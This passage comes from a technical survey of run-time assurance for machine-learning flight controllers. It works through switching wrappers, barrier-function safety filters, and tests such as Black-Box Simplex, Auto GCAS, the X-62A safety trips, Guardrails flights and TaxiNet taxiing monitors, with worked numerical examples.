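The wrapper has to act before the aircraft gets down to 89 m. It makes a decision only once every 0.1 seconds, and until the next decision the learning component may do something worse than hold the descent. Suppose the worst it can do is accelerate the aircraft downwards at 19.6 m/s². In one cycle, the aircraft then loses

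50 × 0.1 + ½ × 19.6 × 0.1² ≈ 5 m

and its descent rate rises to about 52 m/s. Recovering from that rate costs 26 m for the delay and 69 m for the pull-up. Adding the three figures gives a trigger height of about 100 m above the floor.

In a steady descent the aircraft loses 5 m per cycle, so the backup takes over between 95 and 100 m, and the aircraft levels off 6 to 11 m above the floor. The wrapper could wait a little longer if it predicted the effect of the actual command instead of the worst possible one, as an algorithm by Hobbs and colleagues does. Here that algorithm would pass a command to keep the descent rate constant at altitudes down to about 94 m, but it would depend on the aircraft carrying out that command accurately.

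The worst case must have a limit, or no trigger height would be enough. Clamps and rate limits can help set that limit by restricting what the learning component does in a tenth of a second.

The assumption about the half-second delay affects the trigger height more than the length of the cycle does. If the control surfaces stay where the learning component left them until the backup takes effect, the aircraft may keep accelerating downwards during the delay, and the trigger height rises to 131 m. The table gives the height above the floor at which the backup must take over, for three descent rates.

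| Descent rate | Recovery alone | With one worst-case cycle | With the downward acceleration also continuing through the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 28 m | 35 m | 53 m |
| 50 m/s | 89 m | 100 m | 131 m |
| 100 m/s | 305 m | 326 m | 382 m |

Doubling the descent rate more than triples the height needed for recovery alone, because the pull-up term grows with the square of the speed. Measurement errors also add more height at higher speeds. If the aircraft is descending 5 percent faster than its sensors measure, recovery takes 8 m more height at 50 m/s and 29 m more at 100 m/s.

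### Finding the recoverable set

The formula for d(v) is simple because the example has only a height and a descent rate. Models of real aircraft have many more variables, and engineers have to compute R before or during the flight.

One method, used before the flight, is to look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and never increases while the backup is flying. If every state in which this quantity is below some value lies inside A, an aircraft that starts in that region cannot leave it while the backup is flying. The region is usually smaller than the true recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a weight on a damped spring, whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. Their region is an ellipse that covers about 69 percent of the allowed square. The backup could also recover from some states outside the ellipse, so a wrapper that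 used it would intervene in those states unnecessarily.

*Formally Verified Switching Logic for Recoverability of Aircraft Controller* (Lal, McKinnis and colleagues, 2021) enlarges such a region for a small unmanned aircraft flown by a neural network. The backup is a linear quadratic regulator, a conventional controller that multiplies deviations from the desired state by fixed gains. The paper starts from a safe zone that experts drew up from earlier flights without problems. In this zone, for example, the speed stays within 15 feet per second of its normal value and the angle of attack within about 5 degrees.

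They modeled the aircraft under backup control with a linear equation, ẋ = Cx, where x is the deviation from normal flight. To find the states from which the backup can reach the safe zone within a time T, they ran the equation backwards from the zone, using ẋ = −Cx. They calculated the resulting states at a series of separate moments and combined them. The combined set may miss some recoverable states, but in the model it never includes an unrecoverable one. Most approximation methods for this kind of problem do include unrecoverable states, which would be dangerous here because the wrapper would sometimes switch too late.

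The researchers tested the switch in simulated flights run on the aircraft's actual flight computers. The network flew ordinary routes so steadily that they had to design an oddly shaped route with sharp turns to make the wrapper intervene. The backup controller flew 220 of the 3,401 control steps with the smallest zone they calculated and 56 with the largest.

Their guarantee is weaker than the safety property because it ensures only that the aircraft will return to the safe zone within the time T, and the aircraft could stall on the way. The linear model is also least reliable in a stall, where the airflow over the wing changes abruptly. On the hardware, delays meant that the switch was using an out-of-date aircraft state, so the team rewrote code from Python in C++, which is faster. Low-cost sensors could not measure angle of attack or sideslip directly, and the software that estimated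 these angles could go badly wrong during a large disturbance, when accurate estimates mattered most for switching.

The alternative is to simulate the backup during the flight. At each cycle, the computer predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if the backup took over at the end of the cycle. It cannot simulate an unlimited time, so engineers first identify a small set B that they know to be safe indefinitely, such as circling at a safe height. The computer then has to check only two conditions:

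φ(t; x) ∈ A for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and φ(T; x) ∈ B

Simulating in flight avoids the need to map all of R in advance, and it works better in a changing environment because engineers only need to update the simulation. But a longer prediction is more sensitive to noise and model errors. The computer also checks the predicted path only at separate points, so it can miss a brief violation between them unless it uses smaller steps or adds a margin. Hobbs and colleagues expect designers to rely more on in-flight simulation as aircraft models become more complex.

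### Returning control to the learning component

The wrapper can return control to the learning component as soon as its check passes. In the altitude example, it would do so once the backup had slowed the descent to somewhere between 7 and 14 m/s. If the learning component were still commanding a dive, the wrapper would have to intervene again almost immediately, and the two controllers could keep alternating just above the floor. The proof still holds as long as each check accounts for a new half-second delay, but Hobbs and colleagues note that rapid switching can wear out actuators, interrupt equipment and alarm passengers.

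A common remedy is to keep the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the aircraft reaching a particular flight state, or a human operator deciding to release it. Designers can also set a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away.

Some backup controllers never return control. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simulated six-rotor drone whose backup turns off the motors and opens a parachute, so an unnecessary intervention ends the mission. They used reinforcement learning, which trains software through rewards and penalties, to decide when to deploy the parachute. The software received a penalty of 1 for leaving the permitted area and an adjustable penalty for deploying the parachute. The trained software consistently performed better than a switching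 rule designed by engineers.

This puts learned software inside the wrapper, where a mistake is more serious. Lazarus and colleagues limited the risk by using a weighted sum of a few features, such as wind, speed and distance to the boundary, instead of a neural network that would be hard to verify. But training with a penalty for leaving the area does not prove that the drone will stay inside it. The approach is better suited to choosing when to intervene within R than to deciding where R ends.

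### Black-Box Simplex

Ordinary Simplex needs a backup that engineers have verified before the flight. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this requirement with a check during the flight. The backup can be a neural network or any other planner, and it can make mistakes.

In each cycle, the main controller proposes a command. The backup controller then proposes a plan, a sequence of commands that starts with that one and is meant to end somewhere safe. A trusted checker simulates the plan. If following it would keep the aircraft within its limits forever, the checker stores it in place of the old plan. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the checker keeps the old one. The aircraft then carries out the next command in the stored plan.

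This safety proof also works by induction. The first stored plan is safe, the checker replaces it only with another safe plan, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after the aircraft carries out the plan's first command. The backup can therefore fail completely without endangering the aircraft, which can always follow an older plan. The proof still depends on the assumptions about the sensors and the model of the aircraft.

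A checker that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, even though the main controller would never fly the aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which they call transparency. The main controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan. A real backup will not always find a safe plan when one exists, so some nuisance interventions are likely.

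Researchers tested the design on simulated F-16s placed around a large circle, each flying towards the opposite side at 807 feet per second. The main controller was an ordinary autopilot that followed waypoints and would have made the aircraft collide at the centre. The backup used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were a compressed approximation of the system's lookup table, which took up hundreds of gigabytes. ACAS Xu was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. At the start, the stored plan was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever.

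| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The checker required aircraft to stay 1,500 feet apart. With three aircraft, the networks alone let them come within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safe but sent them on unnecessarily wide detours, whereas Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their intended paths. With 15, the aircraft flew a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

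The half-foot margin is credible only in simulation, where the checker's model and the simulated aircraft were the same. Real aircraft would need a buffer for wind, sensor errors and differences from the model. Mehmood and colleagues checked plans under uncertainty for seven simple robots in about two milliseconds, but those robots had linear dynamics, while the F-16 model is nonlinear and has 16 variables per aircraft.

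Computing time is another constraint. The test laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. If it had to simulate all 15 in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions. If the check ran late, the aircraft would remain safe by following the stored plan, but they might spend much of the flight avoiding each other instead of going where the autopilot directed them.

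In these simulations, the backup contained the learned software and the main controller was conventional, which is the reverse of the usual wrapper arrangement. The theorem holds whichever controller contains the learned software, so it also applies to a learned main controller.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-known switch of this kind in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects aircraft from human pilots' mistakes. It entered service on US F-16s in autumn 2014. The system predicts the path a recovery manoeuvre would take and compares it with a digital terrain map. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

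Hobbs and colleagues describe a recovery in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over around the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The wrapper worked as intended in this real emergency. But one recovery is not enough to establish how often the system misses a danger or intervenes when there is none. A predicted path towards the ground is also easier to recognise than many of the errors a learned controller could make.

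The designers took nuisance interventions seriously. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would leave them unprotected.

Engineers defined a nuisance by the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The engineers used the results to choose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS starts its recovery with less time than that left, the intervention does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

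The altitude example meets this standard. At 50 m/s, a trigger height of 100 m leaves about 0.2 seconds before the last possible moment, and the more cautious 131 m leaves about 0.8 seconds. A wrapper can therefore allow for a bad final command and a slow backup without intervening earlier than those pilots would have accepted. However, uncertain terrain data or poor sensors could require further margins that use up the 0.7 seconds remaining within the pilots' limit.

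Putting non-interference first also leaves gaps in the protection. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow, its angle of attack is too high, or a supporting system has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, select a mode with smaller margins for low flying, or turn the system off. These choices are sensible for a crewed fighter, where the pilot is still responsible for the aircraft. A wrapper around a learned pilot would need another way to protect the aircraft in these situations, particularly during landing.

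### Machine-learning pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, is the clearest example in flight of a switching wrapper around learned software. Starting in December 2022, the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA used it to test machine-learning software that flew the aircraft in the Air Combat Evolution programme.

Engineers had proven the aircraft's protective system for testing experimental flight controls in the late 1990s and did not change it for the machine-learning pilots. The system's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one of these limits, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, found the trips disconcerting because the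 situation still seems to be getting worse at first, but he considered the protection very good. He rated every test flight as no riskier than a normal F-16 flight.

A safety trip follows the same general pattern as Simplex, except that the pilot is the last part of the backup. Engineers can analyse the automatic response that stabilises the aircraft, but they cannot prove what the pilot will do after that, so the mathematical argument covers only the steps up to the handover.

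The published flight numbers are modest. The Air Force Research Laboratory lists 12 flight tests with machine-learning pilots between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between its own programme and DARPA's. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights for Air Combat Evolution, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. These changes illustrate a wrapper's practical advantage, since the team could revise the software repeatedly while the safety trips stayed the same.

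The flights included dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disconnect the software during the dogfights, but gives no number for the automatic trips. The software may have stayed well inside the limits throughout, or the trips may have stopped it several times. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the Air Force withheld other details, including how many of the dogfights the software won.

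Limits on the aircraft's own motion also do not prevent a collision with another aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a planned formation flight, treats the X-62A's safety trips as a second switching layer. A separate run-time assurance system is meant to prevent a collision with the lead aircraft, and a safety pilot watches both. This is better than relying on one set of limits for everything, but it again raises the possibility of conflicting recovery manoeuvres.

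AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that tests continued in April 2026, when a machine-learning pilot completed 27 interceptions of a T-38 jet in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme in which engineers tested additional safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. Neither source reports how often the rules or the safety trips intervened. Machine-learning pilots have also moved beyond the X-62. In July, DARPA (2026) announced human-supervised flights on one of a group of F-16s that the Air Force had converted from its standard fleet.

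A safety trip takes control away from the learning component even when a small correction would have been enough. In September 2024, the X-62A also flew with a safety filter called Guardrails, which instead blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes tests with a human pilot, not a learned one.

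## Correcting unsafe commands without switching off the learning software

A wrapper that disconnects the learning component also stops the job the component was doing. Staying close to a limit for long becomes hard, because either the learning component and the backup controller keep alternating or the backup takes the aircraft away from the limit. Some tasks require flying near a limit, such as holding a turn at the highest permitted g or patrolling the edge of restricted airspace. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* gives the need to perform such tasks as the main reason for correcting commands gradually.

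A safety filter, which leaves the learning software connected, needs a numerical measure of how far the aircraft is from danger, while a switch needs only a yes or no from its monitor.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function h(x) provides that number. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside. If ḣ is its rate of change, the filter accepts only commands for which

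ḣ ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. When the aircraft is far inside the safe set, h is large and the aircraft may approach the edge quickly. At the edge, the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall any further.

Let h be the height above a floor, and assume for now that the aircraft can reach any descent rate instantly. With α = 0.2 per second and h = 100 m, the filter allows a descent of at most 20 m/s. If the learning component commands 30 m/s, the filter cuts it to 20. Above 150 m the filter would pass the same command unchanged, and at 50 m it would allow only 10 m/s. If the component keeps commanding 30 m/s from a height of 100 m, the aircraft will be at 37 m after five seconds and 14 m after ten, and will keep getting closer to the floor without ever reaching it.

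The proof takes two lines. Multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate e^(αt)·(ḣ + αh), which the condition keeps at zero or above, so the product never falls below its starting value, h(0). Therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

and h stays positive if it starts positive. As with switching, the argument holds whatever the learning component requests.

Engineers choose α to set how early and how abruptly the filter intervenes. For a requested descent of 30 m/s, a filter with α = 0.1 starts to act at 300 m, and one with α = 0.5 starts at 60 m. The upward acceleration needed at that point is α times the descent rate, so the later filter needs 15 m/s² instead of 3 m/s².

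### Choosing the closest permitted command

Many commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter has to pick one. Active set invariance filtering picks the one closest to the request. Hobbs and colleagues describe it for models of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·u, where u is the command. If u_des is the requested command and U is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out, the filter sends

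u_act = the u in U that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x)

If the request already satisfies the condition, it is the closest permitted command, and the filter leaves it unchanged. The model is linear in u, so the condition is too, and finding the closest permitted command is a quadratic program. Computers can solve these reliably whenever a permitted command exists.

The choice of correction is less obvious over rising ground. Suppose the ground climbs 1 m for every 10 m forward, and the requested command for an aircraft 100 m above it is a forward speed of 150 m/s and a descent rate of 10 m/s. The aircraft's height above the ground would decrease at 25 m/s, but with α = 0.2 the limit is 20 m/s. Cutting either the descent rate by 5 m/s or the forward speed by 50 m/s would be enough. The safe command closest to the requested one changes mostly the descent rate, reducing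 it to 5.05 m/s and the forward speed to 149.5 m/s.

Engineers decide what "closest" means. If they made a change in descent rate count ten times as much as the same change in forward speed, the filter would instead reduce the descent rate by 2.5 m/s and the forward speed by 25 m/s. Either command is safe, but the two would affect a learned autopilot trying to stay on schedule very differently.

Each further limit adds another condition, and the filter looks for the closest command that satisfies all of them. As part of an airworthiness analysis, *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) argues for a neural network controller that if the aircraft satisfies every barrier function now, the filter must be able to find a command that keeps them all satisfied at the next step. Checking each barrier function separately isn't enough, because there may be no command that satisfies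 two conditions at once, even if each can be satisfied on its own.

The filter also predicts ḣ from a model, which may be wrong. A robust barrier function requires the condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range. If gusts can add up to 5 m/s to the descent, the filter in the first example can allow a descent of only 15 m/s at 100 m and none at 25 m. The aircraft is safe in any gust within the range, but the filter unnecessarily keeps it out of the lowest 25 m in calm air.

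### Actuator limits

In a real aircraft, the controls produce an acceleration, which takes time to change the descent rate. If h is only the height, ḣ is the current rate of climb or descent. No command can change that rate at the moment of the check, so the filter would have nothing to adjust.

One solution is to include the speed in the barrier function, by subtracting the height lost in a pull-up (here without the backup's delay). With z as the height above the floor, v as the descent rate and a as the greatest upward acceleration, this gives

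h = z − v²/(2a)

Hobbs and colleagues use the same construction for a vehicle approaching a wall. If u is the commanded upward acceleration, the barrier condition becomes

u ≥ a·(1 − α·h/v)

When h is zero or more, the right-hand side is at most a, so a full pull-up always satisfies the condition. The table uses the aircraft from the switching example, which was descending at 50 m/s and could accelerate upwards at 19.6 m/s².

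| Height above the floor | Least upward acceleration, α = 0.2 | Least upward acceleration, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 314 m | 0 | no restriction |
| 200 m | 8.9 m/s² | no restriction |
| 114 m | 15.7 m/s² | 0 |
| 64 m | 19.6 m/s² | 19.6 m/s² |

With α = 0.2, the filter stops the descent from getting faster at 314 m, where a switch would not yet intervene. Hobbs and colleagues likewise found in simulation that filters were slightly more conservative than switches. A larger α narrows the difference but makes the correction more sudden.

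A careless choice of barrier function can leave the filter with no permitted command. If the designers had kept the plain height and chosen α = 0.5, the aircraft could reach 100 m while descending at 50 m/s without breaking the condition. To keep satisfying it, the aircraft would need an upward acceleration of 25 m/s², which is more than it can produce. Limits can also conflict. A wings-level pull-up at 19.6 m/s² puts about 3 g on the aircraft, so the barrier function in the table would fail if a 2.5 g limit also applied. A gust can have the same effect by pushing the aircraft outside the safe set.

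Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller that takes over from the filter when the optimisation has no solution. By then the barrier proof no longer applies, and the backup might not be able to save the aircraft.

The safer course is to find a barrier function for which some permitted command exists at every point of the safe set. This was easy with two variables. It is harder for a real aircraft, because the available acceleration depends on speed and a banked aircraft may have to roll level before it can pull up effectively. A general equation defines the largest possible safe set, but the work of solving it grows very quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values for each of eight variables would have 10¹⁶ points.

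### Blending with a backup manoeuvre

Guardrails, the filter that flew on the X-62A, avoids this search by using a backup manoeuvre. It simulates the manoeuvre in flight, as some switching wrappers do, but uses the result to calculate a margin. As before, φ(t; x) is the predicted state after t seconds, and the prediction must end at time T in a small set B that is known to be safe. If c(x) is the distance to the nearest limit and b(x) the corresponding distance inside B, the barrier function is

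h(x) = min( smallest c(φ(t; x)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, b(φ(T; x)) )

For an altitude floor, h is usually the height above the floor that the aircraft would have at the lowest point of its recovery. The states where h is zero or more form the safe set.

An optimising filter can use this barrier function, but it has to calculate how a small change in the present state would shift the whole predicted path. For a model with n variables, this means solving n + n² equations at every step, or 72 for an eight-variable aircraft. Guardrails does without the optimisation and takes a weighted average:

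command sent = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command

λ = exp(−β·max(0, h))

Here β is a positive constant that engineers tune. When the margin is large, λ is close to zero and the request passes almost unchanged. When the margin is zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. This is enough to prove safety on the model, because the backup keeps the aircraft inside the safe set once it reaches the edge. An average of two commands within the actuators' range is normally within that range too, so the filter normally has a valid command to send.

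For example, take β = 0.02 per metre, a requested descent of 30 m/s and a backup that commands level flight. With a margin of 100 m, λ is about 0.14 and the filter allows a descent of 26 m/s. At 50 m it allows 19 m/s, and at 10 m it allows only 5.4 m/s.

Unlike an optimising filter, the blending formula adjusts commands without checking whether they are dangerous. With a margin of 50 m, it would reduce even a gentle descent of 5 m/s to about 3 m/s, although a barrier condition with α = 0.2 would allow up to 10 m/s. As the aircraft approaches a limit, it therefore responds less and less to the learned controller's commands, including safe ones.

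### The Guardrails flights

The developers of Guardrails first tried this kind of blending on small drones flown by a human pilot. In outdoor tests, a drone flying at more than 100 km/h stopped before crossing a vertical geofence. They then flew it on the X-62A with the US Air Force Test Pilot School between 9 and 20 September 2024, and published the results in March 2026. To their knowledge, the X-62A flights were the first to use a barrier-function controller on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Earlier work on such aircraft had been limited to theory and simulation.

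The five test flights covered 14 test points. A human pilot tried to exceed the limits on g, altitude and position, first separately and then in combination. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever was shorter. Turning kept the aircraft away from a geofence, and staying level kept it away from the altitude floor and ceiling.

Guardrails enforced g limits of 0.2 and 4 by clamping the commanded g, rather than by using a barrier function or blending. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick and requested far more than 4 g, the clamp held the command at the limit, but the measured load still went over by a fraction of a g. In the developers' model, the load follows the command with a simple lag and cannot overshoot, but the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way. The developers say that a margin below the limit or a better model would remove the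 overshoots.

In the altitude test, the aircraft started just under 21,000 feet, between a floor of 18,700 and a ceiling of 22,700. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed within these limits. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some influence, and λ dropped quickly when the pilot turned away from a limit.

The geofence test needed more forceful corrections. The aircraft flew straight at the boundary, and Guardrails gradually banked it until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the restricted airspace for about 25 seconds. During this time, λ was close to 1 and the aircraft barely rolled.

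In one of the combined tests, the pilot approached the fence and the floor at the same time, while descending at about five degrees. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees while commanding between 1 and 3 g to stop the descent. In another, with all three kinds of limit active, the pilot turned away from the fence, regained control, and then banked 75 degrees back towards it with the nose dropping. Guardrails turned the aircraft away again. When the pilot pulled up hard at the floor, Guardrails allowed the pull-up but capped it at 4 g. The longest published test lasted ten minutes and included repeated attacks.

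The paper reports a 100 percent success rate for the test points. This is fair for altitude and position, but for the g limits it holds only if the small overshoots count as successes.

Guardrails also made the aircraft bounce gently near the altitude floor for about 50 seconds while the pilot kept pushing down. As the aircraft approached the floor, λ rose and the backup pushed it up. This increased the margin, so λ fell and the pilot's command pushed the aircraft down again. Giving the backup more weight near the floor would have reduced the bouncing, but the developers wanted the pilot to keep some control there. Guardrails also started to intervene relatively far from the floor. Tuning β can't easily fix both faults, because a smaller β gives the backup more weight near the floor but also makes Guardrails intervene even earlier.

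The safety proof applies to a simplified model of the X-62A with eight variables. The model treats the aircraft as a point mass with no sideslip and zero angle of attack, and leaves out wind and changes in airspeed. In some tests the real aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the developers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. Without these limits, the filter could keep the aircraft above the floor and inside the fence while it slowed towards a stall. The paper cites barrier-function work on drones and walking robots that succeeded with even simpler models, but this is only indirect evidence that a simplified model is adequate for a fighter. The floor was far above the ground, so the tests could reveal modelling errors without putting the aircraft in danger of hitting the ground.

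### A calculated blend

*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the oscillation in simulation and proposed a way to remove it. The simulated aircraft flew at 200 m/s towards a geofence under a controller that commanded it to cross. The exponential blend kept the aircraft inside, but λ swung between 0 and 1 and the aircraft rolled back and forth along the fence.

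Their filter instead calculates the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier condition at each point of the predicted backup path. For point i, let a_i be the amount by which the requested command satisfies the condition, which is negative if the command violates it. Let b_i be the improvement from using the backup command instead. The condition is then a_i + b_i·λ ≥ 0, and the answer is

λ = the largest of 0 and −a_i/b_i, over all points where b_i is positive

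If the request falls short by 10 units at the worst point and the backup would improve on it by 40, λ is 0.25. If the request satisfies the condition everywhere, λ is zero, so this filter leaves safe commands unchanged. In the simulation, the aircraft flew smoothly along the fence. The calculation needs no optimisation program and, for the eight-variable model, uses 24 equations instead of 72.

The filter still applies one λ to every command, so it moves the pull-up command towards the backup's even when only roll needs to change. Van Wijk and colleagues considered a separate weight for each command, but this would require optimisation again. They reported no flights, so the remedy has not been tested against the kind of modelling errors that caused the g overshoots on the X-62A.

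### Filters around learned controllers

The Guardrails paper presents the filter as suitable for human and machine pilots, but no learning software was flying the X-62A in these tests.

This does not weaken the mathematical argument much. A pilot trying to cross a limit tests the filter harder than a learned pilot that happens to stay away from it. The flights are good evidence that a blended filter can run on a fast jet and override large, persistent commands.

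These results are weaker evidence of how a filter would behave with a learned controller. A learned controller may reverse its commands faster than a human can move a stick. The proof also assumes that a tiny change in the aircraft's state does not make the requested command jump, and a network that chooses from a list of manoeuvres can break this assumption. Learning software may also treat the filter's resistance as a fault in the aircraft and try to correct it, whereas a human who feels the resistance knows that the filter is causing it.

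*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) reports this last problem in simulation. A conventional controller flies a fixed-wing drone with help from a neural network, which is trained by reinforcement learning before the flight. In the air, the network keeps adjusting 12 estimates of how the drone differs from its model, and the controller uses them to correct its commands. A barrier-function filter limits bank and pitch to 30 degrees and limits how fast the drone can rotate.

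Twice during the simulated flight, the guidance system requested an attitude outside the limits. The filter reduced the command, so the drone's response differed from the one expected. Because the network had no information about the filter, it treated the difference as a modelling error and strengthened its own correction. Its estimates grew until they reached their fixed bounds. The team warns that this could make the aircraft less stable, and the wrong estimates could remain for a while after the filter stops intervening.

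Raguse and colleagues solved this by including the filter's correction in the reference model, the equations for how the drone should respond. If the filter removes part of a roll command, the reference model produces correspondingly less roll. The correction then cancels out of the error that the network is adjusted to reduce, so the network responds only to real differences between the drone and its model. With this change, the drone followed safe commands accurately, and the estimates did not run to their bounds. However, the learning software now needs a signal from the filter, so engineers can no longer place the filter around any component without changing that component.

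The same design also reduces the extra margin for disturbances. An observer estimates the disturbance from the drone's measured rotation, so the filter's margin only has to cover the error in that estimate. If D is the fastest rate at which the disturbance can change and L is the observer's gain, the error eventually settles to D/L or less. A large but steady disturbance therefore needs very little margin. Engineers still have to know D, which is difficult for an aircraft that may suddenly lose part of a wing.

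Recent drone flights have not filled the gap left by the Guardrails tests. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes three indoor flights in which a filter running 250 times a second steered a four-rotor drone around obstacles on its planned path. The rotors' torque changes how fast the drone rotates, then its tilt, then its velocity, then its position, so the filter extends the barrier condition through all four steps. The filter supervised a conventional controller that planned ahead with a model.

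Other teams have flown filters that learn. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a filter that updated its model of a 38-gram drone during the flight kept the drone a safe distance from an obstacle in an 18 km/h wind. *Neural Barriers* (2026) describes similar experiments in which a neural network trained on roughly the last 60 seconds of flight data while the filter kept the drone at least 1 m from the centre of each obstacle. Learning can make a filter more accurate in conditions its designers did not model, but a bad prediction can make the filter accept an unsafe command.

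The filters in *Neural Barriers* and the obstacle-course flights got the drone's position from motion-capture cameras around the test area. An aircraft in service has to calculate its margin from its own sensor readings.

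## Checking the sensor data and the learning software's own state

The wrappers described so far depend on data about the aircraft's position and motion, which the learning component sometimes supplies. If it gets the position wrong, the resulting command can look normal, and a monitor that relies on the same position will not detect the error.

Boeing's experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, is a much-studied example. A camera on the wing photographs the pavement ahead. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between its nose and the centreline). An ordinary controller then steers. *GUARDIAN* (2026), a study of safety filters for systems like this, uses the steering rule

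steering angle = −0.74 × cross-track error − 0.44 × heading error

Suppose the aircraft is 5 m left of the centreline and pointing straight ahead, so it needs 3.7 degrees of right steering. If the network estimates that it is 2 m right of the centreline, the controller commands about 1.5 degrees of left steering. The wrong command is smaller than the correct one, so a clamp would not catch it. On a taxiway that extends 8 m to each side of the centreline, a barrier function using the network's estimate would calculate that the aircraft was 6 m from the nearest edge when it was 3 m away.

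Ordinary conditions can cause such errors. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont and four co-authors varied the starting position, the clouds and the time of day in a flight simulator, and let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds at a time. Boeing required it to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, but in some conditions it strayed well beyond that.

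### The taxiing demonstration

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a wrapper that Collins Aerospace (Cofer's employer) and its partners built around Boeing's taxiing platform for a DARPA programme. The wrapper followed the ASTM F3269-17 standard and had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily.

Monitors can check the learning component's inputs, internal state or outputs, but this wrapper relied mainly on the state of the aircraft. Three monitors estimated the cross-track error without using the network:

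- The GPS monitor added up GPS velocity readings. It was the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor found the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It took over when GPS was missing or less accurate, and it also corrected the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor worked from measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate. It was used only when the other two were unavailable.

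The corrections matter because errors build up. A constant error of 0.05 m/s in the velocity puts the position off by 3 m after a minute. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the acceleration causes a position error of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute.

A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the network's training data, to help determine when the aircraft could resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

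One program continually selected the position monitor with the highest confidence, and another used the result to command normal speed, a slowdown or a halt. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, along with a proof that they were correct. The proof covers the decision logic, but the positions fed into it can still be wrong.

The slow command gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty. It also shortens the stopping distance, which enlarges the recoverable set for braking, the backup here. In an invented example, an aircraft braking at 2 m/s² needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s, but only about 6 m from 5 m/s. If it is heading 10 degrees away from the centreline, it moves 4.3 m sideways while stopping from the higher speed and 1.1 m from the lower one. With the edge 8 m from the centreline and a position uncertainty of 1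 m, the wrapper must brake by the time the aircraft is 2.7 m off the centreline at the higher speed, but can wait until 5.9 m at the lower one.

To test the wrapper, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The wrapper intervened in both cases to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer's slides show individual runs and give no rates for missed hazards or needless stops, so they show that the wrapper can work but not how often it does.

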